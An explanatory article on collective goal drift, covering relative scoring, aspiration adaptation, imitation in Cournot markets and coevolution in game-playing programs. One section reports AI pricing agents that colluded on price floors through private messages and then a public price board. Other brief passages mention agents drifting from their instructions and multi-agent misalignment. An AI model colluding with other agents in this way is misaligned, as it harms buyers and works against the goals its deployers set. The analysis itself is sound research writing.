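# Collective goal drift in adaptive agents that judge themselves against one another

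## How a group can miss its goal while every member scores well

In collective goal drift, the members of a group move together away from their intended goal, while each member checks its own score and finds nothing wrong. This can happen wherever members judge themselves against one another. A firm may compare its profit with its rivals' profits, a game-playing program may count how often it beats copies of itself, and an AI system may treat the agreement of other AI systems as a sign that it is right. Each of these scores depends on what the others do, so it may not change if everyone moves together.

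"Collective goal drift" describes a structure and is not the name of an established field of research. The cases come from separate work in economics, organisation theory and several branches of machine learning, where researchers were mostly studying other questions. Copying firms and self-training programs are grouped together here only because goal, score and comparison are related in the same way in both. Some cases fit this pattern much better than others.

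Suppose a telephone company runs three repair crews and wants them to fix faults on the first visit. This is the *intended goal*, the result that the agents, or the people who set them up, want the group to achieve. The crews are *adaptive agents*, a term for any person, firm, program or model that changes its behaviour based on how well it judges itself to be doing. Each crew bases that judgement on a score called its *self-assessment*. Here, the score is the percentage of faults the crew fixed on the first visit minus the average percentage for the other two crews. It is a *relative score*, like a rank or a win rate, because it depends on how the other crews did.

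In the first year the crews fix 82, 80 and 78 faults, which gives them scores of +3, 0 and −3. A crew rethinks its methods only when it falls more than five points behind, so all three keep working the same way. Some years later they fix 52, 50 and 48, and the scores are still +3, 0 and −3. No crew has a reason to change anything, although half the customers now wait for a second visit. The decline is visible in the number of faults fixed, which is an *outside measure*, meaning a measure of the intended goal whose scale doesn't change when the agents' behaviour does. If the company had recorded the first year's average of 80 and kept comparing the crews with it, it would have had a *fixed reference*, meaning a standard, opponent, dataset or rule that someone holds constant so that a shift common to all the agents becomes visible.

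A change shared by every agent cancels out of their scores, whatever its size or sign. If an agent's result is x and the average result of the others is m, its score is x − m. Adding c to every result changes both x and m by c, so the difference between them stays the same.

The scores also add up to zero however well or badly the crews perform, so the crews cannot all be above average. Here, "every member scores well" means that every crew is close enough to the average to be content. Other comparisons hide other shared changes. A ratio to the average stays the same if every result shrinks by the same percentage, and ranks stay the same under any change that preserves the order. In a two-player game, the members' win rates against each other average one half (counting a draw as half a win) whether they all play well or all play badly.

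This arithmetic keeps a group's drift from appearing in the scores, but it does not cause the drift.

### Why anyone uses relative scores

Relative scores hide some things, but they also have a use. The economist Bengt Holmström gave the standard case for them in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which analyzes how to reward several agents whose effort the employer cannot see, and he retold it in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). In the simplest version, an agent's result is x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is the combined effect of factors the agent does not control, such as market conditions or measurement errors. The employer sees x but wants to reward e. Paying on x alone exposes the agent to luck, and a risk-averse agent will want compensation for that.

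When several agents face the same market, the others' results carry information about ε. If every salesperson in a region has a bad year, the likely cause is the region. Subtracting the group's average from each person's result removes the region's effect and leaves something closer to effort. Holmström's informativeness principle states the general rule: an extra signal is worth including in a contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the agent's own result shows. Other people's results can meet this condition even though the agent doesn't control them, because outside factors also affect the agent's own result.

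Effort can be split into a part g that all the agents share and a part d that is each agent's own, so that x = g + d + ε. If ε is the same for everyone, comparison removes it, as Holmström wanted, but it also removes g. A bad market and a habit of cutting corners that everyone has picked up each change all the results by the same amount, so subtraction removes both.

Holmström's argument still holds for the agents in his model. Each agent gains from one more unit of effort, because the others' average does not rise when that agent works harder, and an employer who knows the agents' preferences can forecast how hard they will work under a given contract. There is no obvious way for the whole group to start slacking together. But a group can miss its goal if its members stop looking for improvements once they are doing well enough, or if they can raise their scores by doing something other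 than serving the goal. Holmström also warned that when people who work together compete on relative results, cooperation suffers or collusion may follow, and that removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

The 1981 discussion-paper version of *Moral Hazard in Teams* states that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information: "Competition per se is worthless." Comparison can filter out luck that affects all the agents. When they share little luck, there is little to filter out, but comparison still hides any decline they have in common.

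### Targets that follow the group

Holmström's employer designs the comparison. In most organisations nobody does, and targets simply follow what people are used to seeing. Richard Cyert and James March built this into *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), where a firm looks for better ways of working when its results fall below its target and otherwise mostly leaves things alone. The target itself moves. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) restate the theory, it depends on the firm's past target, its past performance and the past performance of comparable organisations. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write it as an equation:

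new target = a₁ × (own last target) + a₂ × (own last result) + a₃ × (peers' last result), with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1.

Because the weights sum to one, lowering every firm's old target, own result and peers' results by ten lowers every new target by exactly ten. The equation has no term for the firm's original goal, so a fall shared by all firms carries over in full to their targets.

How closely real targets follow the rule is less certain. Sinha and colleagues tested it on MBA students who ran simulated battery makers and set their own sales targets, which gave 1,457 yearly observations of 336 firms. The estimated weights summed to about 0.78, and the peer term had no significant effect. A rival model fitted the data best. It separates the firm's own history from the social comparison and lets each have a different effect above and below target, and in it the social comparison dominated. Neither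 result is strong evidence about peers, because the teams played against the simulation, never each other, and the "peer" figure was the team's own sales scaled up by the growth of the market. The simulation also bankrupted teams that kept missing their targets, which gave them a good reason to set low ones. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (Mezias, Chen and Murphy, 2002) examined the same influences in the field, and Sinha and colleagues report that the previous target had the most weight there. It seems safest to treat the rule as a list of influences whose weights vary from one setting to another.

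System dynamics, a field that simulates organisations as networks of feedback loops, has much the same idea, called "floating goals". In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2008) calls the harmful form "drift to low performance". An actor compares the actual state with a desired state and acts on the gap, which should keep performance steady. But the actor remembers bad results better than good ones, and lets the desired state slip towards the perceived one. The lower goal narrows the gap, so the actor does less to correct it and performance gets worse. Meadows lists several excuses for letting a goal slip, including "everybody else is having trouble too", which is an everyday version of Cyert and March's peer term. She adds that the slide has to be slow, because a sudden plunge would alarm people into correcting it.

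Small monthly shortfalls can add up to a large decline even when every agent scores well. Suppose a group starts at a level of 100, and each month's target is the group's average from the month before. Every month, each agent delivers 99% of the target, reports that figure truthfully, and regards it as decent. The group's level then falls by 1% a month, to about 88.6 after 12 months and 69.6 after 36, and it halves in under six years.

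If the original 100 gets 10% of the weight in the target, the target is 0.9 times last month's average plus 10, and the new level is 0.99 times that target. The level stops falling when it equals last month's, at L = 0.891 L + 9.9, which gives L ≈ 90.8.

| Weight on the original 100 | Level after 12 months | Level after 36 months | Where the fall stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.6 | 69.6 | nowhere above zero |
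| 1% | 89.2 | 74.1 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| 50% | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

The agents' reports are the same in all four rows, so someone who saw only the reports could not tell a group that had settled at 98 from one falling toward zero. Any weight on the fixed reference eventually stops the fall, but a weight of 1% stops it only at about half the original level.

Meadows proposes either keeping the standard absolute or tying it to the best past performance instead of the recent or the worst. In this example, the second remedy keeps the target at 100, the original and best past average, and the level at 99. The loop can also run upwards. If agents deliver 101% of a target that follows the group, the target would rise to about 112.7 in a year.

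Barlas and Yasarcan (2007), in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulated a similar arrangement, using the floating goal from books by John Sterman and Peter Senge. In their model an organisation has an official goal, but its members work towards an implicit goal that depends on their usual past performance. When the official goal was given no weight, the implicit goal eroded towards what people were used to, and performance followed it. With a weight of one half, performance fell at first and then recovered fully, because the organisation keeps working until it reaches its implicit goal. The agents in the worked example always fall 1% short, so their performance levels off below the goal. Barlas and Yasarcan did not find the full recovery believable. They argued that people lose heart when a deadline is near and the goal is still far off, and they extended the model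 to include this. Their organisation looks back only at its own past performance. The worked example uses the group's average instead, which keeps the loop but spreads it over many agents, none of whom can stop it alone.

But targets that follow the group do not always harm it. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and relative targets in a model where each of many individuals holds one option paying between 0 and 1. In every period, each option's payoff has a probability q of changing to a new random value, and anyone below target switches to a new option at random. When each kind of target was set as well as possible, the long-run average payoff was the same, 1/(1 + √q). For q = 0.1 that is about 0.76, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. The best average-based target was to do at least as well as the average.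 Rank targets could even raise standards. If only the worst performer has to search, that person soon stops being the worst and someone else has to search, so the lowest acceptable result gradually rises, as long as payoffs do not change too often.

The outcome is better in Denrell and colleagues' model because no individual's choice affects anyone else's payoff, the supply of good options never gets worse, and individuals can move up only by finding something better. In the worked example, by contrast, everyone shares and tolerates a steady shortfall. Denrell and colleagues leave interdependent results to future work and say that some of their conclusions may not hold there. Their model is therefore a good argument against blaming relative targets in themselves, but it gives little reason to trust those targets in groups whose members can affect each other's results.

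### When nobody is ever satisfied

Comparison can also fail in the other direction. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026; first appeared in 2025) models an agent with limited time that tries strategies without knowing their rewards in advance. The agent searches until a reward reaches its satisfaction threshold, and then keeps that strategy. A low threshold makes it settle for a poor reward, and a very high one keeps it searching until time runs out. The paper proves that the best threshold is finite but above the average reward. With normally distributed rewards and 100 periods, it is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

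In the next simulations, agents did not know what rewards were available and judged their own against their peers'. In groups of 100 agents over 1,000 periods, comparison with the whole group modestly lowered both the best threshold and the reward it earned. Comparison only with agents that were doing better did a great deal of harm, and groups whose members aimed above the average of that better-off set were never satisfied. When an agent averages its own reward with higher ones, the result is always above its own reward, so every agent except the current leader falls short, however good its results are in absolute terms.

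An agent that is never satisfied draws a new strategy every period and so earns the average reward. An agent that is always satisfied keeps the first strategy it draws, and on average earns the same. In both cases the agent's satisfaction doesn't reflect the rewards available, so a low self-assessment can be as uninformative as a high one. The model doesn't show collective goal drift in the strict sense, because the members rate themselves poorly. It also assumes that search is random and that nobody belongs to a structured social network.

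Meadows uses "escalation" to describe competition in which each side sets its goal slightly above the other's present state. Her examples include arms races, price wars and advertising that grows louder until customers stop noticing it. She points out that escalation is welcome when the sides compete for something worth having, such as a more efficient computer.

### Neighbouring problems

Goal drift can happen in a single agent. A jogger can let a routine fade, and a language-model agent (a model that plans, uses tools and acts in repeated steps) can gradually stop following its original instructions during a long task, which researchers have measured in experiments. Drift becomes collective when agents judge themselves against one another, so that each agent's slip makes the next one's look normal.

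Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that making each AI system follow human intentions separately will not guarantee that a group of them does. This is a position paper, and it takes its proposed mechanisms mainly from research on people, such as the pull towards agreement known as groupthink. It is better evidence that the question is open than that AI groups behave this way.

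Carichon and colleagues list collusion among the risks, citing work by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level. Colluding sellers earn higher profits by acting together. Collective goal drift can occur without any such gain, and without anyone intending it or agreeing to it. The two overlap in a case Holmström warned about, in which workers who are compared with their colleagues all agree to slow down. They keep their relative standing and save effort, deliberately exploiting the same cancellation that the repair crews produced by accident.

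Collective drift is most easily confused with an ordinary badly chosen metric. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. The number of accounts opened is an absolute count, so a manager could inflate it whether or not other managers did the same. One way to separate the two problems is to imagine holding everyone else's behaviour fixed and check whether the agent's score follows the intended goal. A repair crew's score passes this test, because if the other two crews don't change, fixing more faults raises the score and fixing fewer lowers it. It fails only when all three crews change together. The bank manager's score fails even when the other managers' behaviour is fixed, because phony accounts still raise it. The test is hard to run on real firms, because nobody can hold their rivals' behaviour fixed, but it is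 easy with computer programs, because a researcher can save an old opponent and reuse it unchanged.

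## Firms that copy their most profitable rival

Every extra unit that one firm sells lowers the price for all firms in the market, whereas a repair crew that fixes more faults does not change the other crews' counts. A firm can therefore do better than its rivals either by raising its own profit or by lowering theirs by more than it lowers its own. If every firm copies whichever firm earned the most, the whole group can end up making no profit.

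The French mathematician Augustin Cournot published the standard model of such a market in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy everything the firms produce. The firms make the same product, so they all receive the same price.

Suppose three firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm's profit is its margin (the price minus 10) times its output. If the other two firms together produce R, a firm that produces q earns (90 − R − q) × q, which is largest when q = (90 − R)/2. When all three choose their output this way, each produces 22.5 units, the price is 32.5 and each earns 506.25. This is the Cournot equilibrium, where no firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

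The firms would earn more as a cartel. If each held its output to 15, the price would be 55 and each would earn 675. But a firm that expected the other two to stick to 15 could produce 30 and earn 900, which would cut their profits to 450 each. The opposite extreme is the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, where each firm produces 30. The price then equals the cost of 10, and no firm earns a profit.

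### Why copying leads to zero profit

A firm needs to know the demand for its product to calculate its best output. If it doesn't, it can still find out which firm earned the most last period and copy that firm's output. This seems sensible, since the top earner must have chosen well.

Start at the Cournot equilibrium and let one firm raise its output to 25, by mistake or as an experiment. The price falls to 30 and the firm earns 500, which is less than the 506.25 it earned before. But its rivals, still making 22.5, now earn only 450. They see that the firm with the higher output earned more, so they copy it. With all three at 25, each earns 375. The same thing can then happen again:

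| Output of every firm | Profit of every firm | One firm moves to | Its profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 506.25 | 25 | 500 | 450 |
| 25 | 375 | 27 | 351 | 325 |
| 27 | 243 | 29 | 203 | 189 |
| 29 | 87 | 30 | 60 | 58 |
| 30 | 0 | | | |

At each step, the firm that raises its output earns less than before but still more than its rivals. All the firms have the same margin, so as long as it is positive, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Firms that copy it overlook that higher output lowers the margin.

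The process stops when every firm produces 30. If one firm then changes its output by d, in either direction, it earns d² less than each rival. A firm that raises output to 33 pushes the price below cost and loses 99, while its rivals lose 90 each. A firm that cuts output to 27 raises the price to 13 and earns 81 instead of zero, but its rivals earn 90 each. If it then copies the top earner, it returns to 30 and to zero profit.

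The steps can be large. If all the firms make the same amount q, below 30, and one jumps straight to 30, it earns 2 × (30 − q)² more than each rival, so they copy it immediately. One experiment can therefore take the whole group to zero profit, a change that no single experiment can undo. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) proved the general result for identical firms that copy last period's top earner and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the competitive output.

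In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, published eight years earlier, Schaffer had found the same weakness in an argument about survival. The economist Milton Friedman had conjectured that firms survive by maximising profit, so economists can treat the survivors as profit-maximisers. Schaffer showed that this need not hold when firms are large enough to affect the price, because a firm can give up a little profit and reduce the profits of its profit-maximising competitors by more. He called such behaviour "spiteful", although the firm need not intend harm. The firm that earns 500 while its rivals earn 450 is an example.

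If the intended goal is profit, this is a clear case of collective goal drift. Each firm judges itself by the gap between its own profit and the top earner's. That gap is zero when all three firms earn 675, and still zero when they all earn nothing. An outside observer who tracks the profits themselves can see the whole decline.

Unlike the repair crews' relative scores, which hid a decline without causing it, the firms' relative scores also push them towards the bad outcome. If the rivals' output stays at 22.5, a firm that raises its output from 22.5 to 25 lowers its profit by 6.25 but turns a tie into a lead of 50. Its score therefore diverges from the goal even when no other firm changes anything, as a bank manager's score did when phony accounts raised the count. The copying firms' metric is badly chosen and also hides shared changes.

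### Copying someone else, or remembering last year

The result depends on whom the firms copy. Karl Schlag's models, published in 1998 and 1999, also describe people who imitate success, but they predict the Cournot equilibrium in a Cournot market. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, traced the difference to what people can observe. Vega-Redondo's firms look at their direct rivals, whereas people in Schlag's models learn from others who face the same problem against different opponents.

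Suppose three towns each have a market like the one above, and each firm compares itself only with firms in the other towns. One firm raises its output from 22.5 to 25 and earns 500. Firms in the other towns still earn 506.25, because its output doesn't affect their prices, so they have no reason to copy it and it has a reason to return to 22.5. If all nine firms were producing 25 each and earning 375, a firm that cut its output to 20 would earn 400, and firms in the other towns would copy the cut.

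So comparison with other firms can work well if a firm cannot affect their results. Even then, each firm earns only 506.25, because a firm that breaks a cartel actually earns more, and firms in other towns would copy that too.

Memory can also stop the decline in profits. Apesteguia and colleagues note that Carlos Alós-Ferrer, and separately Bergin and Bernhardt, got different results from variants of Vega-Redondo's model in which players remember more than one period. The three-firm example suggests why. If the firms remember that everyone earned 506.25 at an output of 22.5, they can see that the 500 one of them earned at 25 is less, and they all return to 22.5. The remembered profit is a fixed reference for as long as the memory lasts.

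Memory doesn't necessarily undo a decline that has already happened. If all the firms are at 30 and one cuts its output to 27, the best result anyone remembers is the 90 its rivals just earned at 30, so the firm goes back to 30. In this example, firms return to any shared output from 22.5 to 30 after a single experiment. Memory would prevent further decline, but it could leave firms earning very little.

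### What people did in experiments

Laboratory markets give some support to the theory, though people copy much less consistently than the firms in the models. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, had 120 people run firms in groups of four for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1, so total output would be 49.5 in a cartel, 79.2 at the Cournot equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. The researchers varied what the participants knew:

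| What participants knew about the market | What they saw after each period | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Own profit, price and the others' combined output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | The same, plus each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | Own profit only | 93.6 |
| A few general facts | Own profit, plus each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
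| Nothing | Own profit, plus each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because participants in both had the same information about the market. When they could also see what each rival had produced and earned, output rose from near the Cournot level to well above it. The fourth row, which excludes one group with very unusual behaviour, is closest to the competitive prediction of 99.

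The other two rows are harder to interpret. People who saw only their own profit could not copy anyone, yet they also produced far more than the Cournot amount, so high output alone does not prove copying. Huck and colleagues suspected that participants in the last row, who lost money in almost every period, had not understood the situation.

Even with full information, only a minority of participants copied the most profitable firm. Among the 24 people who had that information, the researchers found a statistically significant tendency to move towards that firm's output in six, and towards the output that would have maximised their own profit in 16. Nobody managed to form a cartel. Some participants cut their output to around 12, roughly a cartel share, but gave up when the others took advantage.

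*Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 2002) compared three ways of learning in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, forming beliefs about what rivals will do leads to the Cournot equilibrium, and following the "exemplary" firm, the one that sets the best example for the group, leads to a cartel. Each of the experiment's three information treatments was meant to encourage one of these rules, and the results largely matched the predictions. Copying can therefore lead to the highest profits or to none, depending on which firm the others copy.

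Apesteguia and colleagues tested whether people's output depends on whose results they see. They put 162 participants into three-person markets for 60 periods and changed the groups every period. Each participant chose one of five outputs from 20 to 40, where 20 was the cartel output, 30 the Cournot output and 40 the competitive one. Participants who saw only their direct rivals' results produced 33.0 on average. Those who saw only the results of people in the same role in other markets produced 30.3, and those who saw both produced 31.7.

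The theory predicts this order, and the differences were statistically significant but small. In the researchers' simulations, players who copied the best result 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random produced 37.7 when they watched their rivals. Picking among the five outputs at random would give an average of 29.8, so the observed average of 30.3 is weaker evidence for the Cournot equilibrium than it looks, and the comparison between treatments is more informative than any one average.

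Participants also copied the best result more often when they watched their direct rivals (59% of choices) than when they watched people in other markets (48%), even though copying rivals costs them money. The researchers had no explanation for this difference.

Other results cast doubt on the theory. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) found players in a standard Cournot market "rather reluctant to imitate". The theorem also requires the firms to have identical costs. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that if costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all the firms choose the same output will occur some of the time in the long run.

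A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the three firms each produce 30, but one has a unit cost of 9.9 instead of 10. If that firm cuts its output to 29.9, the price rises to 10.1. It earns about 6 and its rivals earn 3, so they copy the cut. The lower-cost firm can lead the others back towards lower output because its cost advantage keeps it the most profitable. In the laboratory, though, the competitive outcome remained a good prediction even with unequal costs. The 2010 paper's title calls the result "theoretically fragile but behaviorally robust".

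### What happens over 1,200 periods

Most of these experiments lasted about 40 to 60 periods. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran theirs for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, and participants could change their output by clicking on a screen. The 72 participants ran firms in markets of two or three and saw everyone's output and profit after each period. Nobody told them how output determined profit. They got new rivals after 400 periods and again after 800.

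The first 50 periods looked like the earlier experiments, with output rising well above the Cournot level. Output then began to fall, at about the point where the earlier experiments had stopped. In two-firm markets the median profit per period rose from 23.7 in the first 50 periods to 68.5 in the last 400, compared with 69 for a perfect cartel and 40 at the Cournot equilibrium. In three-firm markets it rose from 16.5 to only 26.7, slightly above the Cournot profit of 23.3 and far below the cartel's 49.

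Friedman and colleagues then estimated how participants adjusted their output. Early on, people in three-firm markets tended to move about two-thirds of the way towards the highest output in their market. By the last 50 periods they no longer did this, and instead moved a little over half the way towards their rivals' average output. They also tended to repeat a change in output after their profit rose and to reverse it after their profit fell.

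These two habits together can lead to a cartel without any agreement. Matching keeps the firms' outputs close. If they all cut output a little, all their profits rise, so they keep cutting, even past the Cournot equilibrium. Once output is low, a firm that raises it gains only until its rivals match the increase, and if it cuts back, they follow again. Most participants never learned what their most profitable reply would be.

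The participants still copied one another's output at the end, but they judged success less by who had earned the most and continued to use changes in their own profit as a guide. A firm's own past profit is a poor fixed reference because it keeps changing, but a firm can use it to detect a fall in profit that all the firms share.

Larger groups may not be able to escape this way. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the long experiment and also found collusion between two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive in 1,200 periods, and average output stayed above the Cournot level. When one firm out of four cuts its output, the price rises less than it would with two firms, and more firms have to follow before the cut is profitable.

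### A loss for the firms is a gain for buyers

So far the intended goal has been the firms' profit. Buyers would describe the same events very differently. Their gain on each unit is the difference between the most that a buyer would have paid and the price, and in the three-firm example this adds up to half the square of total output:

| Outcome | Price | Profits of all three firms | Buyers' gain | Total |
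|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 32.5 | 1,518.75 | 2,278.1 | 3,796.9 |
| Competitive outcome | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

Copying the top earner moves the firms from the middle row to the bottom row. They lose all their profit, but the buyers gain more than the firms lose. A competition authority would welcome that outcome but worry about the long experiment, where the firms recovered their profits at the buyers' expense. Whether a change counts as "drift" therefore depends on whose goal the group was supposed to serve.

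Authorities such as the European Commission often let trade associations publish only industry totals, since firms that can see what each rival sells may find it easier to keep a cartel together. Huck and colleagues suggested that publishing each firm's output and profit would be better for buyers, because it had made their experimental markets more competitive. The later experiment makes this advice look risky, at least for markets with two or three firms, because participants there also had this information and eventually used it to collude.

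*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games, including the use of shared resources and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. If contestants copy whoever did best and all end up spending more on a prize of fixed size, they gain nothing as a group from the extra spending. This is much easier to call drift than the outcome in a market, because there are no buyers who benefit.

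### AI agents that agreed on a minimum price

A pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) went in the opposite direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed three to eight AI agents in a market where sellers choose prices instead of quantities, which economists call Bertrand competition. If the products are identical and buyers choose the cheapest, each seller can win the market by charging slightly less than the others. The standard prediction is therefore that the price falls to cost, as it also does when firms copy their top earner.

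The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each was maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel for messages, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all the direct channels, the agents used a public price board to keep matching one another's prices to the penny.

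A seller that expects its rivals to match a price cut immediately has little reason to make one, because it would gain few customers and earn less on each sale. The participants in the long Cournot experiment discouraged increases in output in much the same way, but they needed far more than three rounds. The two results are not directly comparable, because those participants could not talk to each other and had to discover how the market worked.

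The AI agents used the prices on the public board to avoid competing, whereas participants in Huck and colleagues' experiment competed harder when they could see each rival's output and profit. The effect of such information on a market seems to depend on whether sellers use it to imitate the top earner or to coordinate with one another.

The sellers' goal did not drift, because they were pursuing profit and found a way to protect it. Someone who had set up the market to give buyers low prices would see a failure, but relative scores did not cause it, since each agent judged itself by its own profit in money, which a price floor raises if customers keep buying. The game is therefore an example of collusion, which can leave buyers worse off even when every seller measures its own goal correctly.

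Anthropic's report is also brief, and it omits how many times the pricing game was run, which models played and how far the agreed price floors were above cost. The agents did not always find the outcome that was best for them as a group. They could also communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. There they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

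## Programs that improve by playing one another

Firms can check their profit in money, even if they prefer to watch their rivals. A program learning a game often has no comparable measure, because how often it wins depends on its opponents.

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have used *coevolution* to develop programs that improve by playing one another. A computer keeps one or more populations of candidate programs, makes them compete, and fills each new generation with slightly altered copies of the winners. The opponents change in the same way, so every score is relative to the current opponents. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, crediting earlier work on tic-tac-toe, explains that the method is appealing because competition can test a player "even in the absence of an expert player".

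The method can work very well. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, describes the best-known early success, Daniel Hillis's search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of numbers in order. When Hillis tested his networks on random lists of 16 numbers, his best one needed 64 comparisons. Most networks soon passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from better ones. He then let the lists evolve too and rewarded those the networks failed to sort. This produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, also evolved problem-solving strategies together with training cases, and 86 of 100 runs produced high-quality results.

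Researchers in this field call a program's score its fitness, because it determines which programs leave copies. *Subjective fitness* is the score a program gets against the opponents it meets. *Objective fitness* is an outside measure of the program's quality, one that does not depend on those opponents. The adaptive agent here is the population, since a single program never changes and new behavior comes only from altered copies.

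Richter points out in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2018) that researchers usually can't compute a game player's objective fitness, because they would have to test the player against every possible opponent. To study how the two kinds of fitness diverge, they needed games in which both are easy to measure.

### The number games

Watson and Pollack invented three such games in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). In the simplest, a player is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The number is also the player's objective fitness.

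Cartlidge ran a version in which each player is a string of 100 binary digits and its number is the count of ones. Two populations of 25 players start with nothing but zeros, and each generation has three steps:

1. Every player meets five random opponents from the other population. It gets one point for having the higher number and half a point for a tie.
2. To fill each place in the next generation, the computer picks five players from the same population at random and copies the one with the most points.
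3. Each digit in the copy has a 3% chance of mutating, which means that the computer draws it again at random.

This would be trivial for a search that counted the ones, but the coevolving populations can use only the points. Noble reports in the lecture slides *Co-evolutionary Design II* that Watson and Pollack's populations climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents. When each met only one, the populations periodically lost contact and stopped driving each other upwards.

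The failure called loss of gradient, or disengagement, can occur when every player in one population beats every player in the other. All the winners then have the same score, and so do all the losers, so the computer chooses which players to copy at random. Only mutation still pushes the population in a consistent direction. If a redrawn digit is equally likely to be one or zero, the number of ones in a player with n ones changes by 0.03 × (50 − n) on average per generation. At 80 ones, that is a loss of 0.9 per generation, and the population would move halfway back to 50 in about 23 generations.

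Cartlidge made disengagement more likely by giving the "parasite" population an advantage over the "host" population. When a parasite's digit mutated, it became a one with a probability of 75% or 90%, depending on the run. In a typical run at 75%, the populations disengaged for about 25 generations and later for about 250. Each time, they fell back towards the number of ones that mutation alone would produce, 75 for parasites and 50 for hosts. At 90%, they disengaged within 50 generations and did not re-engage.

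The parasites in these runs had perfect scores while getting worse. The hosts were losing every game, so only the parasites fit the description of collective goal drift.

Cartlidge's remedy was to stop rewarding total victory. A parasite's fitness became

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where x is its score as a fraction of the best parasite's score in that generation, and λ is the fraction that earns the highest reward. With λ = 0.75, a parasite at three-quarters of the best score has a fitness of 1, and the top scorer itself has only 0.89. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore leave more copies, and their matches show which hosts are better. In Cartlidge's runs this kept the populations in contact, and both reached higher numbers than they did otherwise.

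The experimenter still has to choose λ, and if it is too low, the populations stay in contact but settle below the best level. The remedy also has to come early. At the 90% setting, it had no effect when Cartlidge introduced it after the populations had disengaged.

Watson and Pollack's next game gives each player several numbers, and the goal is to be high on all of them. When two players meet, the winner is the one with the higher value on the number where they differ most. For example, a player with (90, 40, 40) beats one with (60, 60, 60) because they differ most on the first number, even though the winner's total is 170 and the loser's is 180. Noble reports that players in the ten-number version specialised in a few numbers at a time, and that no generalists evolved.

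Cartlidge compares the programs to tennis players who discover that their opponents react slowly. The players hit the ball harder and harder and lose their other skills, which leaves them helpless against a decent all-round player. One remedy is to split the point for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, so that a win few others achieve is worth more. This keeps different specialists in the population, but it does not solve the problem of combining them into one good player. Another remedy is to keep each player unless some other player does at least as well against every opponent. The collection can become very large, and it is not obvious which player to use when.

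### How quality can fall at a steady 50%

In a variant of this game, each player again has several numbers, but the one on which two players are closest decides the contest. The best possible player still has the maximum on every number, but the winner of a contest is no longer necessarily better overall.

Suppose each player in two populations has two numbers, both 90. A variant with (92, 80) then appears in both populations at once. It is closer to the old players on the first number, 92 against 90, so it wins and its copies take over. The next variant has (82, 82). It is closer to the current players on the second number, 82 against 80, so it wins too. The same two kinds of change can then repeat:

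| Numbers of every player in both populations | True quality (total) | Each population's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 92, 80 | 172 | 50% |
| 82, 82 | 164 | 50% |
| 84, 72 | 156 | 50% |
| 74, 74 | 148 | 50% |

At every step the new players gain 2 on one number and lose 10 on the other, but they win because only the smaller difference decides the contest. A variant with (100, 88) would have had a total 8 higher than the first players', but it would have lost to them, because the second number would have decided the contest and 88 is less than 90.

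The mutations in this example are hand-picked. A variant with (91, 91) would also have won, and a run of such variants would have moved both populations' numbers upwards. But when most of a player's digits are already ones, a random redraw lowers a number more often than it raises it, so a small gain combined with a larger loss is more common than two gains. Noble reports that selection can push objective fitness down in the ten-number game, and adds that this decline is not genetic drift, the aimless change that follows disengagement.

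In the same example, the player with (90, 90) loses to (92, 80), which loses to (82, 82), which loses to (90, 90) on both numbers. This kind of ring is called *cyclic superiority* or intransitivity, and rock, paper, scissors is a familiar case. A population can cycle through such a ring indefinitely, with every generation beating the one before it.

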